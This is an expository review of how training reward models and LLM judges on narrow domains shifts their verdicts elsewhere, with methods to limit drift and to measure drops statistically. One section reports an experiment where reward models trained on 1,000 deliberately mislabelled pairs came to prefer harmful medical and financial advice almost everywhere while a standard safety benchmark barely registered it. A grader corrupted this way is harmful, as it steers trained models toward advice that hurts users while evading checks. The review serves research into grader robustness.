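Chat improved at every size, and Safety hardly changed. Mathematics improved more than code, although all the training examples were programs. This suggests the models learned something more general than how to read code.

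The training data came from a language model that was being trained to program. It wrote several solutions to each problem. Solutions that passed every test counted as correct, and the rest became rejected responses. Both responses in a pair came from the same model, so their style was probably similar, and a reward model would have had to rely on their content to tell them apart.

The developers also added pairs in which the rejected program solved a different problem. Training on these pairs made the reward model much better at spotting code that doesn't answer the question. It might also help the model spot chat responses that miss the point, but the developers compared versions with and without these pairs only on code, so the effect on chat is untested.

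Part of the improvement comes from a weaker preference for elaborate answers. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, agreement rose by 7.0 points for the smallest model and 4.8 for the other two. In the normal comparisons, where both responses have the same style, the gains were only 0.9, 1.5 and 2.4 points. The smallest model lost 1.1 points on the easy comparisons, where the better response is also the more elaborate one. The gains on normal comparisons also indicate better judgement of content, especially in the largest model.

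Training did not remove the preference for length. When the 8-billion-parameter model ranked a wrong program first, that program was on average 28% longer than the correct programs it ranked first. In one example, it gave 3.97 to a short, correct solution and 7.53 to a wrong one more than twice as long.

The chat result also rests on only 129 RM-Bench prompts, so a gain of 2.4 points is equivalent to about three prompts. All three sizes improved, but they were tested on the same prompts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate tests would be.

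### Why AceCodeRM's low scores do not prove a regression

AceCodeRM, another reward model for code, looks like a counterexample. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored 66.7% on RM-Bench's chat pairs, about 14 points below the Skywork model that CodeScaler started from. But its training on code may not be the reason for the gap.

But AceCodeRM did not start from that Skywork model, and the *CodeScaler* comparison has no score for AceCodeRM before its code training. AceCodeRM also scored below Skywork on code (66.9% against 73.6%) and mathematics (65.3% against 75.0%), so it seems more likely to be a weaker grader in general than one whose training made it good at code but worse at chat.

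The larger AceCodeRM, with 32 billion parameters, scored 73.7% on chat and 72.1% on code. Its safety score was 88.0%, slightly below the smaller version's 89.9%. Without scores from before the training on code, we can't tell from these differences what that training did.

AceCodeRM also used looser labels, accepting a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. CodeScaler tried a similar rule with a 70% threshold. When the resulting reward model picked the best of eight programs, the average share of correct choices fell only from 42.9% to 42.4%. CodeScaler did not test this version on chat, so looser labels could still matter more there.

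### Learning to grade from mathematics alone

CodeScaler started with a reward model that could already judge chat. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, instead started with six chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They turned each into two kinds of reward model by training it on mathematics.

An explicit reward model is the usual kind, with a small output layer that produces a score. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score is

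r = β × log [P_after(response | prompt) / P_before(response | prompt)],

where "before" and "after" refer to the language model before and after training, and β is a fixed positive number. The formula resembles the one in *Dr. SoW*, but both probabilities come from versions of the same model.

The table shows average agreement, in per cent, for models trained on mathematics and for models trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat data. For the models trained on mathematics, "other domains" means several versions of the UltraFeedback test and the code pairs in RewardBench. For those trained on chat, it means mathematics and code.

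| Training data | Kind of reward model | Same dataset | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Explicit | 97.1 | 50.5 |
| Mathematics | Implicit | 97.2 | 51.7 |
| Chat | Explicit | 75.2 | 62.1 |
| Chat | Implicit | 64.6 | 72.0 |

The models trained on mathematics were nearly perfect on new mathematics pairs and close to guessing elsewhere. This gap is not a regression, because the models had no earlier scoring skill to lose. Before training, the two probabilities in the implicit model's formula are equal, so every response scores 0. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half right, so the implicit model starts at exactly 50% agreement. Training on mathematics raised its agreement outside mathematics only to 51.7%. The explicit models started with a new, untrained output layer.

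A specialised grader may also fail on slightly different material within its own domain. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones only 51.5%. The researchers found that implicit models depend heavily on the exact words in the training responses. In a simpler experiment, they taught both kinds to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, then paraphrased the answers. The explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models only about 2% of the time.

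These results count against the idea that learning to check correctness is enough to produce a general grader. They do not conflict with CodeScaler's results, because CodeScaler only had to keep and refine abilities that the Skywork model already had.

### Training on deliberately harmful labels

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, showed how far a narrow change can spread when the labels are deliberately bad. They used two general reward models, one based on Llama and the other Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which CodeScaler's developers also started from. The training data was 1,000 medical or 1,000 financial questions, each with a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one. The two answers were similar in length and sounded equally cautious, but the labels always favoured the harmful one.

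For comparison, the researchers trained another version on 1,000 medical questions, each with two sound answers, and labelled the politer answer as better. They then tested all versions on 799 new pairs covering eight kinds of advice. A different language model wrote these pairs, so a reward model could not succeed just by recognising the writing style of its training data.

Before training, the Llama-based model preferred the sound answer in every test pair. The table shows how often, in per cent, it preferred the harmful answer after training.

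| Subject of the test pairs | Politeness training | Harmful medical training | Harmful financial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 22 | 99 | 97 |
| Finance | 3 | 83 | 100 |
| Home and DIY safety | 11 | 100 | 100 |
| Law | 13 | 97 | 100 |
| Careers | 9 | 86 | 98 |
| Sports | 10 | 95 | 98 |
| Technology and security | 6 | 86 | 98 |
| Relationships | 2 | 55 | 90 |

The model preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs outside its training domain after medical training and 97% after financial training. The Qwen-based model reached similar levels. Across all eight subjects, it preferred the harmful answer in 91.5% of pairs after medical training and 95.7% after financial training.

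RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, showed much less damage. After medical training, the Llama-based model's overall score fell by 5.3 points and its Safety score fell from 96.3% to 85.3%. After financial training, the overall score fell by 4.8 points and the Safety score fell to 89.8%. The Safety subset mostly rewards refusals of dangerous requests, whereas in the advice pairs the question is ordinary and the danger is in the answer. A developer who checked only RewardBench 2 would have missed the almost complete reversal.

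Puri and Prakash also trained the language models behind the reward models on the same pairs, and the language models changed less than the reward models did. The Llama chat model gave the harmful answer a higher length-adjusted probability in 24.8% of pairs before training and in 54% to 71% afterwards.

This experiment does not show how much a grader worsens in other domains when it is trained on sound medical judgements. Someone who wanted a better medical grader would label the sound answers as better, but the researchers did not test a model trained that way. The version trained on politeness is closer to ordinary practice, because none of its labels favoured harmful advice.

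Even so, the politeness version preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of all pairs, up from zero, and in 7.7% of pairs outside medicine. This model still got most pairs right, as the researchers emphasise, but a regression of almost 8 points outside medicine from 1,000 harmless examples is large compared with most losses in the earlier sections.

The grader seems to have got worse because training shrank the sound answer's average lead more than it shrank the variation between pairs. Before politeness training, the sound answer led by 37.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 13.3. Afterwards, it led by 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The average lead therefore fell from 2.8 standard deviations to 1.3. If the leads follow a bell curve, the sound answer should then score lower in about 9% of pairs, which is close to the 9.5% that the researchers observed. Developers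 who measured the lead as well as the verdict would notice such a loss earlier.

### What might explain the different results

The starting grader cannot fully explain why CodeScaler improved while the models trained with harmful labels got so much worse, because the 8-billion-parameter CodeScaler and the Qwen-based model with harmful labels started from the same reward model. But it probably explains much of the difference between CodeScaler and the models that Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics. CodeScaler started from a Skywork reward model that had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs, about 500 times as many as CodeScaler's developers added. The chat models in the mathematics experiment had no such training as graders.

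More training data did not lead to more damage either. CodeScaler trained on over 50 times as many pairs as the harmful versions. The comparison is rough because the training settings also differed. Puri and Prakash used a learning rate ten times as high, though they mostly trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

The labels clearly matter. Harmful medical training and politeness training used the same starting model, number of pairs and settings, but the model preferred harmful advice in 87.6% of pairs after the medical training and 9.5% after the politeness training. Accurate labels are not enough to prevent a loss, however, since agreement on the advice pairs still fell after politeness training, even though the answers labeled as politer really were.

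A more promising explanation is that the effect on another domain depends on how closely the quality rewarded in training matches the quality rewarded by that domain's labels. CodeScaler's training pairs and RM-Bench's chat pairs both favor the correct response. Politeness has little to do with whether advice is sound, and the harmful labels directly contradict it. Most of the safety guidelines in *Dr. SoW* have nothing to do with whether a program works. This would explain the direction of each result, but it remains a hypothesis because the studies differ in so many other ways.

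Similarity between domains has some effect, but it does not predict every loss. Puri and Prakash also tested their models on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On these questions, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training, far less often than on advice. But on RewardBench 2, medical training lowered Precise Instruction Following by 11.9 points, slightly more than it lowered Safety, although rules about letters and word counts have nothing to do with medicine.

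Transfer also works better in some directions than in others. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, reward models trained on chat scored 62% to 72% on mathematics and code, while those trained on mathematics scored near 50% on chat and code. General chat data covers many subjects and kinds of error, and this breadth may matter more than how closely the training data resembles the test.

To separate these explanations, researchers could train two copies of one reward model on code pairs, using the same settings and the same number of pairs. The labels for the first copy would favour correct programs, and the labels for the second would favour programs with more comments, whether or not they worked. If only the second copy became worse at judging factual accuracy in chat, the cause would be the labelling criterion rather than the narrow subject.

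## Why narrow training shifts other judgements, and methods that limit it

Training a reward model on code pairs can change its chat scores even if the training data contains no chat, because the model uses the same weights for both. Developers have tried to limit these changes by keeping the model's internal features from shifting, adding general examples to the training data, training very briefly, or averaging the weights of two models. Each method helped in some experiments, although several of the benefits look smaller in the papers' tables than in their summaries.

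### How a code pair changes a chat score

A reward model first converts a response into a long list of numbers, its features. The output layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. Let d be the differences between the features of the chosen and rejected responses, and w the output weights. The chosen response then leads by w · d, and one training step on the pair changes the output weights by

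η × (1 − p) × d,

where p is the probability that the model already gives to the correct label, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. In another pair, with feature differences d′, the lead changes by

η × (1 − p) × (d · d′).

The product d · d′ is positive if the chosen responses in both pairs differ from the rejected ones in similar ways, and negative if they differ in opposite ways. For example, suppose an invented model has only two features, correctness and length. In the training pair, the better program is higher by 1 on both.

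| Other pair | Correctness difference | Length difference | d · d′ | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: a true answer against a false one of equal length | 1 | 0 | 1 | Grows |
| Chat: a short true answer against a long false one | 1 | −2 | −1 | Shrinks |
| Safety: a short refusal against a long, accurate guide | 0 | −3 | −3 | Shrinks |

Two of the leads shrink because the training pair rewarded length as well as correctness. If the two programs had been equally long, the products would have been 1, 1 and 0, and no lead would have shrunk. In CodeScaler, both programs in a pair came from the same model, which may have kept differences in length small.

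Training usually also changes the layers below the output layer. This changes the features the model computes for every response, including chat responses, an effect researchers call representation drift. A feature that used to separate good chat answers from poor ones may become weaker, or the output layer may give it the wrong weight.

### Distance from the starting model

The distance a model has moved may predict how much it forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured that distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible response y:

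KL = Σ P_before(y) × log [P_before(y) / P_after(y)].

If a model used to give each of two answers half the time and now gives them 60% and 40% of the time, the divergence is 0.02. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.51.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the model improved on the new task and its scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written answers, led to similar scores on the new task but much larger losses on those benchmarks, especially after training on mathematics.

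To look for the cause, the researchers took a small network that classified pictures of digits and clothes, and trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, so the network could reach a perfect score in many ways, some much closer to its original behaviour than others. Its divergence from that behaviour on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothes, whichever training method was used. In the language models, divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

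Supervised training could cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network on the correct labels closest to its existing predictions, it forgot less than with any other method they tested. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on how far training moves the model's predictions than on the algorithm.

Luo, Wang and colleagues objected in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (July 2026) that reinforcement learning can cause a lot of forgetting too. They took models that read both images and text and trained them on five tasks in a row: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table shows the average accuracy (%) of a 4-billion-parameter model. GRPO and GSPO are common reinforcement-learning algorithms, and CPO is the researchers' own method.

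| Training | Each task, just after training on it | Same tasks at the end | Eleven other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 59.5 |
| Supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | – |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

Both papers found that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with supervised training, but they disagree about how small the remaining loss is and where to measure the divergence. Luo and colleagues argue that a model can stay close to its old behaviour on the new task and still change a great deal on old ones. The usual KL penalty covers only the new task. In this table, the penalty reduced the loss from 10.9 points to 6.5, but Luo and colleagues report no consistent gain in final accuracy across three model sizes. They also describe the earlier paper as crediting this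 penalty, although Shenfeld and colleagues trained without it.

CPO instead marks the weights that moved most during each earlier task and penalises later changes to them. Marking the same number of weights at random gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered.

Neither team tested graders. The closest evidence from a grader is J1, whose smaller version did worse without a KL penalty. But part of the theory applies directly to LLM judges. Luo and colleagues prove that the average reward on an old task can change by at most

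B × √(H × D / 2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. For a judge that replies with a single letter and earns 1 for agreeing with the label, B and H are both 1. If D is 0.02 on a set of chat pairs, agreement on those pairs cannot have changed by more than 10 points. For a judge that reasons for 1,000 tokens, the same D gives a limit above 300 points, which is no limit at all.

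Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task because a general model has too many old tasks to check. Grader developers usually know that chat and safety matter, so they can measure divergence on those tasks. The measurement needs no labels, so it would work on conversations from real use. A large divergence would show that the grader's verdicts needed checking, but not whether they had become better or worse.

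### Anchoring the features

Le and colleagues tried to limit representation drift directly, with a method called ANCHOR. During training, a frozen copy of the original language model reads the same responses as the reward model. The loss is

preference loss + λ × average squared difference between the two models' features.

The average covers the response tokens in the last layer, and λ is 0.0001. Training takes about 14% longer, but ANCHOR discards the frozen copy afterwards, so the finished reward model takes no more compute to run. The frozen copy was never trained as a grader, so ANCHOR preserves the features of a general language model, not the judgements of an earlier reward model.

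The training labels came from a weaker model. For each preference dataset, the researchers trained a small teacher on half of the data and let it label the other half. A student with 8 billion parameters then learned from the teacher's labels, including its mistakes. They did this with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested each student on the other two datasets of the same kind. Three measures compare the student with its teacher:

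- Raw Gain is the student's agreement minus the teacher's on the dataset they both learned from.
- OOD Gain is the same difference on a dataset that neither of them learned from.
- The Net Transfer Score is the OOD Gain minus any amount by which the student falls below the teacher on the training dataset.

The penalty lowers the score of a rival method called SEAM. A Llama student trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset with SEAM beat its teacher by 10.0 points on Anthropic Helpful but scored 15.7 points below it on HelpSteer3, so its Net Transfer Score was −5.7. With ANCHOR, the student beat the teacher by 8.2 points on Anthropic Helpful and by 3.6 on HelpSteer3. Its Net Transfer Score was 8.2 because there was no loss on HelpSteer3 to subtract.

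A negative score on these measures is not a regression, because the teacher is a different, smaller model.

ANCHOR was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. No ANCHOR student fell below its teacher on the training dataset, so its OOD Gain and Net Transfer Score were always the same number. The 60 comparisons are therefore not all independent, as they rest on 36 separate ANCHOR results.

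Simpler restrictions on training also helped. The table shows how many points the Llama student scored above its teacher after training on HelpSteer3.

| Restriction | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Fewer trainable weights | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Stopping early | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Keeping three-quarters of the weight change | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
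| Penalty on weight changes | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| ANCHOR | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Every restriction improved results on the two unfamiliar datasets. ANCHOR had the best overall balance, but the researchers also chose λ in this setting, which may have favoured ANCHOR slightly.

Keeping the model closer to its starting point did not always help. Making λ a hundred times larger reduced feature drift but also lowered agreement on all three datasets. When the researchers kept only half of the weight change, the student fell 17 points below its teacher on HelpSteer3, perhaps because the output layer was fitted to the fully trained features.

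ANCHOR also failed to help in one case. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its weak teacher's 59.4%. The teacher's mistakes cannot fully explain this, because a model of the same size trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored only 58.4%. The two datasets differ in the kinds of text they contain and in the qualities their labels favour. For example, the preferred response averages 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Keeping the old features does not help much if training on the new labels makes the model weigh them in a way that suits only long answers.

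On average, the ANCHOR students scored 5.5 points lower on an unfamiliar dataset than a model trained on that dataset's own labels. Le and colleagues attribute 5.2 of those points to the change of dataset and only 0.2 to the weak teacher. Without anchoring, the weak teacher accounted for 1.2 points, so ANCHOR removed most of that loss. Le and colleagues do not report results for an anchored model trained on accurate labels, which would be relevant to a developer with good data for one domain. They also caution that drift may not be the only cause of the losses, since the datasets differ in prompts, writing style and labelling rules.

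### General preferences first, then one domain

An earlier experiment does measure regressions, because it trained a general reward model before specialising it. In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B, a pretrained language model, on general preferences and then on one of four domains: academia, business, entertainment, or literature and art.

The data for the last stage came from ChatGPT, which answered 13,000 questions as a researcher, a corporate manager, a talk-show host and a poet. In the entertainment data, the host's answer was always labelled the better one, so the labels mostly rewarded a style rather than accuracy or helpfulness.

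Cheng and colleagues tested two ways to preserve the general judgements. One was to use more general data in the second stage, adding the WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM datasets to the basic data, which covered helpfulness and harmlessness. The other was an imitation loss in the last stage:

loss = preference loss + μ × imitation loss.

The imitation loss trains the model to predict the preferred response word by word, as an ordinary language model would. This may keep the model's features from becoming useful only for the new scores. The table shows percentage agreement, and the rows for specialised models are averages over the four domains.

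| Model | Helpful | Harmless | WebGPT | GPT-4-LLM | Own domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic general data | 73.0 | 72.5 | 64.0 | 90.8 | – |
| Then specialised | 71.3 | 72.6 | 60.7 | 85.4 | 83.1 |
| Then specialised, μ = 0.1 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 60.7 | 84.6 | 82.9 |
| Then specialised, μ = 1 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 61.6 | 84.8 | 78.9 |
| More general data | 73.1 | 72.6 | 71.3 | 96.8 | – |
| Then specialised | 71.6 | 73.2 | 68.0 | 96.5 | 82.2 |

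The final scores only partly support the researchers' conclusion that both methods preserve general judgement with almost no loss of performance in the target domain. Adding more general data reduced the drop on GPT-4-LLM from 5.4 points to 0.3, but the drop on WebGPT stayed at about 3.3 points and the drop on Helpful hardly changed. The added data included training examples from GPT-4-LLM and WebGPT, so neither benchmark was unfamiliar to the model.

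The evidence for the imitation loss is weaker. With μ = 0.1, the setting the researchers recommend, the final scores are almost the same as without the imitation loss. Their conclusion rests on graphs of agreement during training, where the difference looks clearer. With μ = 1, the loss on Helpful fell by about half, but agreement in the target domain dropped by 4 points.

The results behind the average also differ by domain. Without either protection, training on the poet's answers lowered agreement on GPT-4-LLM by 1.7 points, while training on the talk-show host's lowered it by 13 points.

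The largest regression appears only in the appendix. There the researchers also trained the reward model to prefer the original answers to the same questions, written by an older OpenAI model, over ChatGPT's answers in character. Agreement on GPT-4-LLM fell from 90.8% to 33.1%, and on WebGPT from 64.0% to 39.0%, while agreement on Harmless rose slightly. The reward model had probably learned to prefer the plainer answers of a weaker model, the opposite of the preference in GPT-4-LLM. With more general data, agreement on GPT-4-LLM fell only to 78.5%, but agreement on WebGPT still fell by 27 points.

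General training also improved the specialised graders in their own domains. Without it, their agreement in the target domain averaged 77.9% instead of 83.1%, and they did little better than guessing on Helpful and Harmless.

### Four hundred more examples

A short round of extra training can also change a grader considerably. In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) first trained a general LLM judge, FLAMe, on 5.3 million human judgements from 102 tasks. They then created FLAMe-RM by training FLAMe for 50 more steps on four sets of preference pairs about chat, mathematics, code and safety. At eight examples per step, that is about 400 examples, all from datasets already used to train FLAMe. The table shows scores in per cent.

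| Test | FLAMe | FLAMe-RM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | 94.7 | 92.2 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 66.2 | 75.7 |
| RewardBench, Safety | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 94.7 | 93.8 |
| SummFeedback, rating summaries | 48.0 | 53.1 |
| HelpSteer, rating responses | 48.4 | 46.6 |
| ContrSearch, comparing ways to continue a text | 69.9 | 57.5 |

The overall RewardBench score rose from 86.0% to 87.8%, almost entirely because the judge got 43 more pairs right on Chat Hard. It got nine more wrong on ordinary Chat. Of the 11 other tests that Vu and colleagues report, the judge improved on four and got worse on seven. The seven include HelpSteer, even though the extra training included pairs from it. That may be because the judge was trained to compare responses but had to rate them in the test.

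Most losses were under 2 points, but the ContrSearch score fell by 12.4 points. To save money, the researchers used at most 256 examples per task outside RewardBench. The published ContrSearch scores are all consistent with a test of 113 examples, so the drop would amount to 14 examples.

Brief training can also show in advance which data will help or harm a given domain. Vu and colleagues took a partly trained judge, trained a separate copy on each task for up to 3,000 steps, and rated the effect on each RewardBench category from −1 for harmful to +2 for helpful. They then trained a new judge, FLAMe-Opt-RM, from the beginning, giving more weight to the helpful tasks. It scored 87.0% on RewardBench with about one twenty-fifth as much training data as FLAMe.

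But they chose the weights using RewardBench, and FLAMe-Opt-RM scored only 48.7% on ContrSearch and 35.9% on HelpSteer. They had looked for another test to guide the choice, but results on their other tasks correlated only weakly with RewardBench. A developer could use the same procedure to protect chat and safety by rating each dataset by its effect on those domains, then measuring the final result on pairs not used for the ratings.

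### Merging a maths model into a reward model

Merging adds knowledge of a domain without any preference pairs from it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, combined a general reward model with a language model that other researchers had trained to solve mathematics problems. Each weight in the merged model is

merged = λ × specialist + (1 − λ) × reward model.

With λ = 0.35, a weight of 0.20 in the specialist and 0.40 in the reward model becomes 0.33 in the merged model. Merging weights this way only makes sense if the same weight has a similar function in both models, so both must come from the same original model, here LLaMA-2-7B. The specialist has no output layer for scores, so the merged model keeps the reward model's.

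Lin and colleagues tried two mathematics specialists, MetaMath and MAmmoTH, and a code specialist they trained themselves. The table gives percentage agreement on RewardBench.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 95.8 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 78.9 | 68.2 |
| + MetaMath | 95.8 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 85.7 | 79.6 |
| + MAmmoTH | 96.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
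| + code specialist | 96.1 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 84.3 | 71.8 |

Merging with MAmmoTH raised agreement by 17 points on mathematics and 5.2 on code. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures for code.) All three merges improved both code and mathematics, so the specialists seem to have contributed something that the two domains share.

The main text reports no significant loss in other domains, but the appendix acknowledges drops in Chat Hard and Safety, which for MAmmoTH are 2.9 and 0.8 points. The original reward model scored below the 50% expected from guessing on both sections, so it had little skill there for merging to damage. The merged models chose the wrong response slightly more often, perhaps because they favoured compliance or fluent answers more strongly. Testing whether merging does real harm would require a reward model that was good at Chat Hard and Safety before the merge.

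Lin and colleagues also merged a reward model and a mathematics model that were both based on Mistral, another language model. Agreement on mathematics rose from 55.0% to 85.0%, and agreement on code fell from 93.5% to 92.6%. Chat Hard improved this time, but Safety fell again. The researchers connect the fall in Safety to earlier work, in which removing safety examples from a reward model's training data improved its judgement of reasoning. That result suggests that the two abilities may compete.

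The researchers recommend setting λ between 0.2 and 0.5, because agreement falls when the specialist dominates. Developers need some labelled pairs from the target domain to choose the value, and could check chat and safety pairs at the same time. Trying ten values requires no further training, so it takes little more compute than running the benchmark ten times.

In the code pairs, the correct program's average score lead shrank steadily as λ increased, but the merged model at λ = 0.35 ranked more pairs correctly than the original model.

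### Separate specialists or one mixed model

A developer can avoid interference between domains by training a separate grader for each one. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) compared three 400-million-parameter specialists with a single model of the same size trained on their combined data. The figures show percentage agreement on RewardBench, with Chat and Chat Hard combined.

| Graders | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
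|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One mixed model | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |

The mixed model was worse than the specialists in every domain, and by 14.5 points on Reasoning. TIR-Judge found the opposite at 4 to 8 billion parameters, where mixed data worked better than chat or reasoning data alone. Size may explain the difference, since a small model has less room to keep features for several domains apart. But the specialists also had an advantage, because Pan could choose different training settings for each domain. For example, the best Reasoning specialist used a method that updates only a small set of added weights.

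Pan then averaged the three specialists' weights, but the merged model did not work well in all domains. DogeRM's merge instead gave most of the weight to one general reward model and kept its output layer. Pan's merge had no general model to build on, because each specialist had learned only one domain.

As in RLAR, the system has to send each prompt to the right specialist. Pan does not report how the Reasoning specialist scores chat responses or how the Chat specialist scores refusals, so it is unknown how much choosing the wrong specialist would affect grading accuracy. Many real prompts also belong to more than one domain. For example, a request for code that breaks into someone else's computer needs a grader that can recognise working code and also prefer the refusal.

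## How large a drop is acceptable

No agreed threshold separates a harmless drop from a harmful one. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) covers the related decision of whether an LLM can replace human annotators, and says there is "no universal standard" for how well it has to score. Researchers who specialise graders usually report the drop and call it small.

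A benchmark contains a limited number of pairs, so the measured drop may differ from the true one. A developer first has to work out how large the true drop could be, then decide how large a drop the grader's users can accept and in exchange for what improvement.

### Drops that researchers have accepted

The table shows three losses outside the target domain, in percentage points, with the words the researchers used for them.

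| Source | Change to the grader | Where agreement was lower | Drop | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues | Tools behind a domain check | Chat, Chat Hard and Safety combined | About 2 at worst | "minimal" |
| Lin and colleagues | Merging with a maths or code model | Chat Hard | 2.0 to 3.1 | "no significant degradation" |
| | | Safety | 0.7 to 1.1 | |
| *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* | Training with a code tool | Chat and Safety in RM-Bench | Slight | "without sacrificing much" |

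These losses are hard to compare because the tests differ in size and the baselines differ. A drop of 3.1 points on Chat Hard is 14 pairs out of 456, while 2 points on the combined test is 31 pairs out of 1,554. The slight loss in the last row is measured against a text-only judge trained on the same data, not against an earlier version of the same judge.

None of these researchers said in advance what size of drop would be too large, so readers cannot tell whether the researchers would also have called a 4-point drop minimal.

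### The error of a measured drop

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Another sample would have given a somewhat different drop, and the standard error estimates how much the drop typically varies between samples.

When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends working with the difference on each question instead of comparing two overall scores. For a grader, a pair counts as +1 if only the old version got it right, −1 if only the new version did, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. With b pairs newly wrong and c newly right among n,

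drop = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The second formula follows from the first. The mean squared difference is (b + c)/n, and subtracting the square of the drop gives the variance. Dividing the variance by n and taking the square root gives the standard error. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured drop.

Suppose a change to the grader makes 80 of 1,554 pairs newly wrong and 49 newly right. Accuracy drops by 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.73 points, so the 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points. The same drop would be less certain if more verdicts had changed in total.

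| Newly wrong | Newly right | Drop | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| 80 | 49 | 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| 150 | 119 | 2.0 | 1.05 | −0.1 to 4.1 |

A reader can calculate b − c from two published agreement rates, but not b + c, which is needed for the paired standard error. The reader could treat the two scores as if they came from separate samples, but that ignores the pairing. If agreement fell from 85% to 83% on 1,554 pairs, this method would give a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95% interval for the drop of −0.6 to 4.6 points. Researchers could avoid the problem by publishing b and c.

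A domain check limits the standard error as well as the drop. In Findeis and colleagues' experiment, tools ran on about 406 of the 1,554 pairs, so b + c could not exceed 406 in a typical run. Even if all those verdicts had changed, the standard error would have been at most 1.3 points.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but in some benchmarks they aren't. The code pairs in RewardBench use the same 164 problems in six programming languages, and a grader that misunderstands a problem in Python will probably misunderstand it in Java. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error 1.9 times as large on a similar test, which has the same maths questions in several languages. The standard error became three times as large on a test with many questions about each reading passage.

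RM-Bench has the same problem because it makes nine comparisons for each prompt. Its 129 chat prompts yield 1,161 comparisons, which contain less information than 1,161 separate prompts would. A simple remedy is to average the nine differences for each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 129 averages.

### Why repeated runs measure something else

Findeis and colleagues ran most of their graders five times and used the standard deviation of the five results as error bars. These measure how much a grader's verdicts vary when it judges the same pairs again, not how much the drop would vary on other pairs.

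Miller separates the two sources of variation in a model's average score:

variance = (variance between questions + average variance between repeated answers) / n.

Repeating the test reduces only the variance that comes from the model answering the same question differently each time, and reducing the rest requires more questions. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. By the formula for that example, five runs reduce the total variance by 53%, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than 67%.

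A reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so five runs on the same chat pairs would have a standard deviation of zero. The drop on a new set of pairs could still be 1 point or 3.

Setting an LLM judge's temperature to zero makes its answers less random, but doesn't solve the problem either. Miller advises against doing so just to reduce variation. In another of his examples, it removes the variation between answers to the same question but triples the variation between questions.

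Similar drops for several baseline graders are also weaker evidence than they appear. If all of them judge the same 1,554 pairs, an unusual selection of pairs can skew every result the same way.

### Ruling out a drop that is too large

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test a drug that may be cheaper or easier to take than an existing one but slightly less effective. They use a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new drug is worse by more than a set amount, called the margin. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) is the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for drug developers on the method.

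The researchers set the margin before they see any results. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference, and the new drug passes only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. The EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, specifies a two-sided 95% interval or the equivalent one-sided 97.5% interval.

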